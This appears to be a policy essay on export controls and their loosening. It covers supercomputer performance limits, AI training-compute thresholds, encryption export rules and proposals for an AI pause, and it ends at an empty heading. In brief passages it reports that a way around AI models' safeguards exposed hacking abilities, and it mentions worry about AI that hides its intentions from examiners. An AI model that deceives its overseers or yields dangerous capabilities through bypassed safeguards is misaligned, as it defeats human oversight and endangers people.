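Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University argued in a 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments that a useful limit must be above the level at which machines are too common to control and below the level that important military work requires. They judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. Many American security programmes ran at about 7,000 or at 10,000 and above. A limit of 7,000 was therefore just about defensible in 1996, but would not be for long.

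GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objects that the study gave no real evidence that these computers were uncontrollable. GAO's own analysis suggested that countries such as China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The study's conclusion and GAO's could both be true, because few foreign companies made such computers, but American companies sold too many of their own for anyone to track them all.

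By 1999 the administration had stopped looking for a performance level below which computers had no military value. It told Congress that none existed and that it had based the new limits on what it could still control. In 2002 machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. In practice, the government had given up controlling most of the computing power that weapons designers use.

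People disagreed over whether this mattered. Cray applied in 1990 to sell India a supercomputer, but the deal collapsed in 1993 after years of review, by which time India had built its own. Exporters called the case a horror story because they had lost a customer and gained a competitor. Supporters of the controls replied that the review had delayed India's nuclear weapons work by four years. A limit that only delays can still be worth having, depending on what the delay is for, but the administration never assessed this for the supercomputer limits.

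### Russian weapons laboratories and the law of 1997

The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military. The number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. In February 1997, Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had obtained several American supercomputers for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Silicon Graphics had sold them without a licence. Its chief executive said the Russians had described the work as environmental science, although the laboratory mentioned its nuclear explosives on its website. An IBM subsidiary had illegally supplied 17 computers to another Russian weapons laboratory and later paid an $8.5 million fine.

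Johnston describes buyers in China who ordered computers of about 1,900 MTOPS, just under the limit for military users, and then added circuit boards to make them faster.

Congress responded in November 1997 with a section of the annual defence bill. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of several agencies objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Afterwards, officials had to check that each computer was where it should be. The president could raise the 2,000 level, but first had to give Congress six months' notice and a report on whether other countries could supply such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect American security. The White House threatened to veto the bill over these provisions but backed down.

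Despite the law, presidents raised the limits five more times between 1999 and 2002. The law also rarely led to a full licence review. Of the 4,092 computers that the government approved for tier 3 countries between November 1997 and August 1999, only 141 needed a licence.

The new duties stayed in force as the threshold rose, so the controls became looser in one respect and stricter in another. A backlog of checks in China was already building up in 2001 and stood at about 700 by January 2002, including some on computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls on supercomputers, but that the 1997 law obliged him to keep them. The Commerce Department said in 2002 that it needed a new law to replace MTOPS, a measure of speed that hardly anyone still defended, and the government did not adopt a different one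 until 2006.

### GAO's case against the last increase

President Bush's report to Congress on the January 2002 increase predicted that servers scoring nearly 190,000 MTOPS, built with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, would be widely available early that year. It named ten companies as makers, including Dell, IBM and Hitachi. When GAO contacted all ten, it found that only Unisys was producing such a server in May 2002. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to make one.

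The prediction had come from industry. A lobbying group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had asked for a higher limit in August 2001, and Commerce had not done its own study of foreign availability. Officials said the industry had made its case informally and the department lacked the resources. The report also contained little about military uses and did not assess the effect on national security, although the 1997 law required both.

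An industry representative argued for acting early, telling Congress in 1993 that a company can't prove foreign rivals sell a comparable product until it has lost customers to them. When performance doubles every year or so, a forecast that is a year too early also does limited harm. But few sales were at stake. In 2001 Commerce received 16 applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one. Companies were lobbying mainly for sales they hoped to make in China later.

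The State Department argued in its defence that the limit no longer mattered because anyone could link cheap computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had made much the same argument two years earlier, calling the system ineffective because people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence. Clusters were a good reason to doubt the old limit, but they didn't show that the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS was right. 70,000 is well short of that figure, and clusters were harder to operate than to build. The Defense Department had also concluded in October 2001 that a cluster did not match a single machine of the same nominal speed.

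The United States also made this change without its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose limit remained at 28,000. The European Union formally complained that nobody had consulted it. Without CoCom's veto, any government can raise its limit first and give its own companies an advantage, which pushes the others to follow.

### Training-compute thresholds in AI rules

AI rules also use numerical thresholds to identify frontier models. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP of training compute in the EU and 10^26 in the main American measures. Crossing it usually triggers duties such as risk assessments rather than a requirement to get permission.

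In the EU, the European Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. *Article 51*, as published by the Commission, requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". As of July 27, 2026, it had not done so, and the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, also left the threshold unchanged.

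An internal Commission note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote for the news service MLex that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

American thresholds have not changed either. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a temporary threshold of 10^26, to apply until the Commerce Department defined a better one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had replaced the threshold. California's technology department will recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

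There is no reliable current count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs. Epoch AI counted 33 up to about mid-2025, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks puts today's leading models at about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If training compute grows four to five times a year, it takes about three years to grow a hundredfold, which fits a threshold that the EU chose in 2023.

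Sacks was criticising a federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A rough calculation partly supports him. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run, so 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, that costs $14 million to $21 million. A well-funded start-up can afford this now, and more will be able to as chips get cheaper. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most technology companies adapt or rent models rather than train large ones from scratch.

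Presidents raised the supercomputer limit seven times in just over eight years, while the EU has left its threshold unchanged since the Act took force in August 2024. One likely reason is that the AI rules burden companies less. A supercomputer maker that needed a licence could lose the sale to a foreign rival, but an AI developer that crosses the 10^25 threshold must do more paperwork and testing and can still sell its model. The Commission also could not enforce the rules until August 2026, so complaints may grow. The Act sets no schedule for reviewing the number, which makes delay easy.

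A rule could avoid repeated amendments by tying its limit to the technology already available. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight model. The control would therefore have loosened automatically as open-weight models improved.

### What a training threshold misses

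The supercomputer limits applied to single machines, which became the wrong thing to measure once machines could be linked in clusters. A training threshold has a similar weakness because it counts only the computing used to make a model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that developers increasingly improve results by having a model reason at length before it answers. The EU's formula leaves out this computing, which takes place each time someone uses the model. Two models on the same side of the threshold can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much computing their users devote to each answer.

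Caputo also suggested that developers might be running out of gains from larger initial training runs, partly because they were running short of text. If Sacks's figure of 10^27 is about right, total training compute has kept growing, and the leading developers remain far above every threshold. The gap is more serious for smaller models, which may stay below the thresholds and still become dangerous with enough computing power when they are used.

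The AI Act names both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to revise its threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because ordinary developers begin to exceed it, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach a dangerous capability without exceeding it.

Better algorithms make the useful range for an AI threshold narrower than it was for supercomputers. Suppose that a dangerous capability now takes 2 × 10^26 FLOP and that many companies can afford 10^25. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, and cheaper chips raise the amount companies can afford by 40% a year, the two figures will meet in about two years. After that, any threshold low enough to cover the dangerous capability would also cover many ordinary developers.

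The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more than this power suggests, because regulators have too few staff to examine every model and need a simple way to choose which ones to examine. The February note is consistent with this expectation. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reports that the Commission had put off further work on the criteria for designating models.

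## Why encryption export rules were loosened

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of ones and zeros, can read it. A longer key is harder to guess, and for most of the 1990s American export rules limited the length of keys in exported products. The government raised this limit several times, as it did the supercomputer limits, and largely abandoned it in January 2000.

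The encryption rules were also unusual because the first restriction covered nearly everything, whereas the chip controls grew out of bans on single companies.

### All cryptography as a munition

After the Second World War, almost all buyers of cryptography were armed forces and governments, and the US State Department classed the whole field as munitions. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that exporters needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the product and the final customer. Approval took weeks or months, and companies that sold through resellers often didn't know who the final customer was. Officials had to consider foreign availability when licensing dual-use goods, but the munitions law let them refuse a sale even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere.

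In the 1970s the government tried to extend its control from products to research. IBM had developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for civilian use, and academics had invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted a power like the one the Energy Department claimed over nuclear research, where information counts as secret as soon as someone produces it. The NSA hoped a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency for an opinion.

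Export rules then gave the government some of the influence at home that it had failed to get directly. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making two versions of a product was expensive, and foreign customers would know they were getting the worse one. Many Americans therefore bought products with weak encryption or none, although no law limited what they could use. As more civilians came to need encryption, the unchanged rules affected more people and so became stricter in practice.

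### Key length, Clipper and key recovery

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so it has 2^16 = 65,536 times as many. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, to speed up export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. This limit probably satisfied neither side. A personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month, so it was too weak to protect business secrets. The NSA had to decide within a fraction of a second whether to keep an intercepted message, and even weak encryption would interfere with that if enough people used it.

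The government then offered to allow longer keys if companies preserved its access. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, a chip with 80-bit keys, and planned for federal agencies to hold copies of those keys. Critics objected to the secret algorithm, the special hardware and the government's possession of the keys. Clipper became a federal standard, but few people bought it. Later proposals, called "key recovery", let private organisations hold the copies.

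| Date | Longest key on easier export terms | Possible keys, compared with 40 bits | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40 bits | 1 | An approved algorithm |
| 1993 | 80 bits | 1.1 trillion | Clipper chip |
| August 1995 | 64 bits | 16.8 million | Key recovery |
| October 1996 | 56 bits | 65,536 | A plan to add key recovery within two years |
| October 1996 | No limit | | Key recovery already in the product |
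| September 1998 | 56 bits | 65,536 | No key recovery needed |
| January 2000 | No limit | | A government review before the first sale |

In *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, Denning (1997) defends key recovery as a way to give users strong encryption while letting police read messages with a court order. Key recovery could also help companies, which can be locked out of their own files when an employee loses a key. Police had some evidence that encryption was a growing problem. It appeared in about 7 of the 350 cases (2%) that an FBI computer team handled in 1994 and in 25–30 of 500 cases (5–6%) in 1996.

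These proposals were partly meant to shape domestic use. The Clinton administration left Americans free to use any encryption they liked, but hoped that federal purchases and export incentives would make key recovery normal. It also drafted a bill that would have set a prison term of up to five years for using encryption without key recovery to further a crime.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. The Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) made the change formal in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The move loosened controls less than it seemed to, because the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce as well, the Justice Department gained a role in decisions, and encryption still faced stricter rules than other software.

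Under the 1996 policy, companies would lose permission after two years to export 56-bit products without key recovery. By the end of January 1997, 48 companies had joined an alliance to develop key recovery, but only three had general licences to export strong encryption under the new rules. In September 1998 the government cancelled that restriction and made 56-bit exports easier, though by then customers around the world wanted 128-bit encryption. It also allowed keys of any length for banks, insurers, health care and online commerce in 42 countries, according to *Strong Cryptography* (Reinhold, 1999).

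### Books, disks and the Bernstein case

In the early 1990s the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Somebody posted it on the internet, and it spread around the world. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, but prosecutors never charged Zimmermann. Reinhold suggests that they couldn't establish who had exported the program. Diffie and Landau point instead to MIT Press's publication of PGP's source code as a book. The government didn't challenge the book, although it was printed in a typeface that computers could easily scan, so anyone abroad could turn it into a working program.

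The export rules treated source code, the text that programmers write, differently on paper and on a disk. Anyone could legally send abroad a textbook that contained source code, but the State Department refused to let the engineer Philip Karn export a disk of the same code. Karn sued in 1994, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington dismissed his constitutional claims as "meritless".

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success in court. He had asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and it said he needed one for the source code, for an academic paper about it and even for instructions in English. He sued in February 1995, won in the district court, and won again in a federal appeals court in May 1999, by two votes to one.

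In the main opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Fletcher held that the First Amendment protects cryptographers' source code because they use it to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The export rule required permission before publication, which is a "prior restraint" that American courts very rarely accept. It also set no firm deadline for decisions, gave officials unlimited discretion and did not let applicants appeal to a court. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that the basic function of encryption source code is to control computers. According to Internet Library, the third judge, Myron Bright, sided with Fletcher but saw merit in the dissent and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

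The decision never took effect. On September 30, 1999, the court's chief judge withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug 1999), but the rehearing never happened. Diffie and Landau say the court declared the case moot after the government changed its rules. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the government settled and let Bernstein post his code. In both accounts, the case ended without a final answer to the constitutional question.

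### Which pressures loosened the rules

Export rules kept strong encryption out of most commercial products, though they never stopped determined users from getting PGP. Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. In December 1996, only 10% of public websites offered encrypted connections, although low demand also kept use down. This record doesn't fit the popular explanation that controls on software are bound to fail because software costs nothing to copy. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call that the lesson people usually draw from the episode.

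Copying became a larger problem when businesses adopted open-source software in the mid-1990s. Americans could export an operating system without encryption, and foreign programmers could then add it. The government could no longer rely on a few identifiable companies to enforce its policy.

The foreign availability of encryption is also easy to overstate. Denning cites a December 1996 survey that found 1,393 encryption products worldwide, 570 of them (41%) from outside the United States. But Trusted Information Systems, which conducted the survey, sold encryption itself, and a count of products doesn't measure their quality or sales. The program SafePassage is better evidence. Foreign users of Netscape's or Microsoft's 40-bit browser could install it and get 128-bit encryption, so getting around the export limit took little more than installing a program.

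Competition from Europe influenced the later decisions most clearly. In 1998 the United States persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to exempt mass-market products from controls only if their encryption keys were 64 bits or shorter. Then reports about Echelon, an American-led interception network, convinced many Europeans that the United States was spying on their companies. In June 1999 Germany announced its support for exporting strong encryption, and a year later the European Union ended controls on encryption trade among its members and close partners. The United States matched this within weeks, having promised in January 2000 not to leave American exporters at a disadvantage if Europe acted.

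Industry's estimates of its losses are weak evidence. A coalition of computer companies estimated that $30 billion to $60 billion of revenue was at risk by 2000, and the Economic Strategy Institute estimated losses of $37 billion to $96 billion over five years. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded in 1996 that nobody could estimate the cost with any confidence. It still recommended looser rules, even though its panel included many former officials.

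Industry's political influence is easier to demonstrate. *The 1999 Crypto Year-in-Review* (Schneier, 1999) reports that more than 250 of the 435 House members sponsored the SAFE Act, a bill to free most encryption exports. That was a majority, but short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto if everyone voted. Five committees had approved the bill, two of them with amendments that would have kept the controls. On September 16, 1999, before the full House could vote, the administration announced that it would loosen the rules itself, which let it keep control of the details. Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support, made the announcement.

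The free-speech cases probably had more effect on source code than on commercial products. Under the new rules, anyone could post open-source encryption online after emailing the bureau the code's web address, and the change helped the government end a case it feared losing in the Supreme Court. But Bernstein's argument concerned text that programmers read, so it doesn't by itself explain why the government also loosened the rules on commercial software, which most companies sold in a form that only computers could use.

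Public code-breaking discredited particular key-length limits. In January 1997 RSA Data Security offered $1,000 to the first person to break a message with a 40-bit key. *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997) announced that about 250 idle university computers, together trying 100 billion keys an hour, had found the key in just under three and a half hours, after testing about a third of the possibilities. The decoded message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken 82 years. The demonstration therefore supported a higher limit. The government had already offered one with conditions, and it waited another 20 months before removing the key-recovery condition.

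Opposition to looser rules also weakened inside the government. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies could sell strong encryption everywhere. Diffie and Landau add that key recovery suited police with court orders better than intelligence agencies, which wanted to intercept foreign messages secretly, so the agencies supported the policy less strongly as it developed.

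In 1999, Congress, an appeals court and several European governments all turned against the encryption export controls. This explains the timing of the loosening much better than copying and foreign products do, since those had already undermined the controls for years.

### September 11 as a test

The government did not restore the old encryption rules after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which came 20 months after it had loosened them. Senator Judd Gregg of New Hampshire called for controls on encryption soon after the attacks, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea after several weeks. This suggests that security shocks do not reliably bring back old restrictions.

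In *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, published seven months after the attacks, Diffie and Landau argue that the reasons for loosening the rules still applied. Businesses still needed encryption, and foreign suppliers could still provide it. The NSA had accepted both changes made in 2000, knowing that they would leave it unable to read some messages. There was also no evidence that encryption had helped the hijackers avoid detection. In their later account, Diffie and Landau add that investigators seemed to learn more from whom terrorists contacted than from what they said, and that encryption usually doesn't hide whom someone contacts.

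Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography and both authors worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, so they had a stake in the outcome. But they correctly predicted that the controls would not return. By 2001 companies had also begun to build strong encryption into products used worldwide, and new export rules could not have recalled those products.

The September 11 attacks did expand government power in other ways, as Congress widened surveillance within seven weeks by passing the Patriot Act. Higgs's theory may therefore fit American surveillance after 2001 even though it fails for encryption. Similarly, in 1994, while Clipper was failing, Congress required telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. Few officials in 2001 believed that encryption controls would stop terrorists, whereas CoCom's members could plausibly believe after the Korean War began that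 a longer embargo list would weaken the enemy's army.

### What stayed under control after 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to private buyers in most countries. Companies had to submit most products for a one-time review before exporting them, but could start selling after 30 days if the bureau raised no objection. They could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments. Other products, including equipment for protecting national communication networks, still needed a licence for government buyers. This preserved much of the control that mattered to the NSA, whose main targets were such networks.

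The rule kept some reporting duties and the restrictions on seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran and North Korea. In October a second rule with the same title, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items*, removed the waiting period and the special treatment of government buyers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

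The loosening of encryption export rules counts as a reversal under the definitions used for the other cases. The restriction began at its peak, so the retained fraction is undefined and the case is little help in judging whether narrow restrictions grow. It is good evidence that a government can give up most of a broad restriction within a decade.

### Published code and AI model weights

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download and run it. Something similar happened with PGP. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control once they publish the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses the encryption case to argue that restricting access to such models would mostly move the danger to places where governments have more trouble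 seeing it.

The comparison between encryption and open AI models is stronger because capable open models are also available from foreign developers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced as an open-weight model in July 2026, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated cyberattack run by British and American government testers. The leading American models averaged 28.5. Restricting American open models would therefore still leave foreigners with a capable alternative. When American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in 2026, companies campaigned against it. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce their risks.

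A large model is much harder to run than PGP, however. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, and holding them in memory takes about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely people use the largest open models, even though they can't stop people from downloading them. The controls do little to limit the use of smaller models that run on a laptop.

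The free-speech argument is also less certain for weights. Fletcher's opinion relied on the fact that people write and read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads billions of learned numbers that way. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A different Lawfare article argues that language models are a form of "pure speech" because developers make them out of human expression. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends free-speech safeguards in any licensing system. The Bernstein opinion lists the usual safeguards: a short deadline, quick access to a court, and a requirement that the government prove its case there.

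Closed models differ from both PGP and a book because their developers keep the weights private. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, reportedly because a way around the models' safeguards had exposed dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. Encryption export rules had also restricted domestic users because companies couldn't easily serve them separately. The government soon exempted some trusted partners, and on July 1 international access to Fable resumed with tighter safeguards. The episode showed that officials can cut off a closed model within days, but that doing so is disruptive enough to create immediate pressure to relent.

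Advanced chips and large training runs are the least like encryption. Nobody can copy a chip over the internet, few companies can make an advanced one, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them. A bargain like key recovery might also work better for chips. Key recovery failed partly because customers could buy encryption without it, but buyers of the best AI chips have fewer alternatives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests a similar bargain, which would ease restrictions on chip makers that add certified safety features.

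The September 11 test may also be a poor guide to how governments would respond to a disaster caused by AI. Encryption mainly protected its users, and the public could not see the intelligence the government lost because of it. If an AI model helped someone shut down hospitals, the public would see both the harm and the model's part in it, and a senator who proposed controls the next day would probably have more support than Gregg did. Controls on weights that people had already downloaded would still be hard to enforce, so the new rules would more likely target chips, hosted models and future releases.

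## Temporary bans, expiry dates and open-ended safety standards

American encryption rules stayed loose after September 11 partly because restoring the old ones would have required a decision that few people in power wanted to make. Legislators are often divided or busy, so a restriction's future depends heavily on what happens if they do nothing, which in turn depends on the restriction's legal form.

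| Legal form | If nobody acts | Who has to act to change that | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or law with an expiry date | It lapses | Supporters | US ban on assault weapons, 1994–2004 |
| Halt that ends when a condition holds | It continues | Opponents | A pause on AI until developers prove it safe |
| Ordinary law | It continues | Opponents | US export control law of 2018 |
| Schedule of future targets | It tightens on set dates | Opponents | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
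| Standard with no fixed endpoint | It can tighten as safety measures improve | Opponents | US radiation rules |

Officials may call a halt "temporary" whether it has an expiry date or only a condition for ending it. A six-month halt ends unless its supporters persuade legislators to renew it. If a halt lasts until somebody shows the technology to be safe, the burden of showing that falls on those who want to resume.

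### Barnett's case that an AI pause would last

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Later that year, Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argued that governments would tend to extend such a pause. The reasoning runs as follows:

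1. Suppose governments require developers to prove that a new system is safe before they release it.
2. No known method can provide that proof. Many researchers worry most about an AI that hides its intentions even from people who examine it closely. Without a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, Barnett doubts that developers could meet the standard in decades, let alone six months.
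3. Restarting would look more dangerous the longer the pause lasted. Computing power would keep accumulating, so developers could train far more capable models as soon as the pause ended. Governments that foresaw this jump might extend the pause or lift it very slowly.
4. People with other reasons to oppose AI, such as fear for their jobs, would campaign to keep the pause in place.

Barnett puts the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%. An indefinite pause means legal restrictions that have no fixed, predictable end date and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a world without regulation. The restrictions could eventually end. Advanced AI means AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at a running cost of less than $25 per hour of thought.

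The range covers a temporary pause that governments extend indefinitely, an openly indefinite ban, and regulation so strict that it amounts to one. It also allows for the possibility that nobody pauses AI at all. It therefore differs from the probability that governments would extend a temporary pause once it began. If there were a 30% chance of a temporary pause, and governments would extend half of such pauses indefinitely, extension would account for 15 percentage points of the total. The range is a personal judgement with no deadline, so it would be hard to prove wrong. By December 2026 no government had ordered a general halt to frontier AI development.

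The argument depends most on the assumption that governments will insist on proof, but they could accept less. The Commerce Department let foreigners use Anthropic's Fable model again once the company had tightened its safeguards, without proof that the model was safe. But Fable was a finished product with paying customers, who noticed its absence immediately. A halt to training would deprive people of models they had never used, so the pressure to lift it might be weaker.

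Some supporters of a pause want a demanding safety standard. A commenter on Barnett's essay favoured a moratorium leading to permanent restrictions on any systems that "aren't pretty rigorously provably safe". The commenter also suggested that experts could approve particular kinds of AI as research showed how to use them safely, which would let a pause end in stages.

### What happened to earlier halts

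Barnett divides past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. Several of Barnett's examples don't fit this division well. Two other cases, one from California and one from American nuclear testing in 1992, support the argument better than some of those examples do.

| Halt | Planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | When scientists had assessed the hazards | Scientists resumed most work in 1975 under new precautions |
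| Nuclear tests, 1958 | After a year, but renewable | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | After nine months | Presidents extended it for more than 30 years |
| Human cloning in California, 1997 law | After five years | The state made its ban on reproductive cloning permanent in 2002 |
| Older German reactors, 2011 | After three months | The reactors never restarted |
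| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | When a new policy was ready | Officials lifted it in 2017, and the president ordered another in 2025 |

In 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to voluntarily postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because altered bacteria might spread dangerous genes outside the laboratory. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions based on each experiment's estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in 1978.

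Nobody had proved the experiments safe, but the scientists had begun asking how much containment each one needed instead of whether the work was safe. This is the best historical objection to Barnett's argument about proof. Cambridge, Massachusetts, also shows that a halt can be extended and still end. In 1976 its city council stopped the riskier experiments for three months, extended the halt by another three, and let the work resume in early 1977 under a city ordinance.

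Gain-of-function research can make a virus more dangerous or easier to spread, usually to learn how natural strains might evolve. The US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced case-by-case review. The pause lasted more than three years, though Barnett lists it among the moratoriums that ended quickly. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research on a wider range of organisms until officials wrote a stricter policy.

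Barnett's nuclear example needs the largest correction. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped all their nuclear tests, including underground ones, whereas Barnett describes a moratorium on above-ground tests that later became law through the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The moratorium collapsed before the treaty existed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and set off the largest bomb in history two months later. The three governments negotiated the treaty after another two years and the Cuban missile crisis, and it still allowed underground tests. The American halt of 1992 is much closer to what Barnett has in mind, since Congress ordered it for nine months and successive presidents kept extending it.

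Many places also settled on a ban on human cloning, but often without a temporary ban first. Germany banned it in 1990, and Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001. In the United States, President Clinton stopped federal funding in 1997 and asked private researchers to hold off, but Congress never agreed on a national ban. California did follow Barnett's pattern. Since 2015, Congress has used a yearly spending bill to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications involving changes to human embryos that children would inherit. The restriction would lapse if Congress left it out of the bill, but Congress has renewed it every year.

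Germany is the strongest of Barnett's original examples, but its 2011 nuclear moratorium brought back an earlier restriction that still had many supporters. A 2002 law had committed the country to phasing out nuclear power, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's government weakened it in 2010 by extending reactor lifetimes. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Merkel suspended the extension for three months, and the oldest reactors shut down. That summer parliament voted to close all the others in stages, and the last three closed in April 2023.

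Whether a halt ends seems to depend more on who would benefit from lifting it than on whether anyone can prove safety. Biologists were eager to resume recombinant DNA work, and they advised the government on when to allow it. Few researchers or companies had plans that a ban on human cloning would disrupt. An AI pause would face richer opponents than any of these halts did, which makes automatic extension less likely than Barnett suggests. However, a disaster that turned the public against AI could outweigh that opposition.

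### Long halts without a police state

Barnett also argues that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state, because training AI keeps getting cheaper. Suppose an international ban made computing hardware 11 times as expensive. If hardware prices halve every two to three years, as they have since 1945, progress would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. If better algorithms also halved the computing needed every nine months, a rate that Barnett cites for image recognition, progress would cancel it in about two years. To maintain the pause, governments would then have to stop research on algorithms, which people can do almost anywhere.

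AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a reply published in October 2023, accepts that a long halt is plausible but disputes that it would need such extreme measures. Its main example is American nuclear power. In 1973 the government expected nuclear plants to supply about 56% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s, and no reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. Society continued to function, and the slowdown did not require a police state.

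AI Impacts gives several reasons to expect the same of AI. A few cities and countries produce most of the innovation in any industry, and when regulation crushes an industry in one of these places, the work often doesn't move elsewhere. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Algorithms would improve much more slowly during a long pause because money and talented people would leave for other fields. If that is right, the two-year figure above is far too short.

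The reply makes a convincing case that ordinary governments can hold a technology back for decades, but some of its other examples are weak. It says that nobody developed the use of nuclear explosions in construction, but the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes and dug a reservoir with one. AI Impacts also concedes that people can do AI research remotely and copy a finished system easily, neither of which is true of a reactor. The reply's historical evidence covers pauses of about 50 years, so it offers little guidance on the million-year pause that, according to Barnett, the philosopher William MacAskill has suggested.

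### How the American radiation standard tightened

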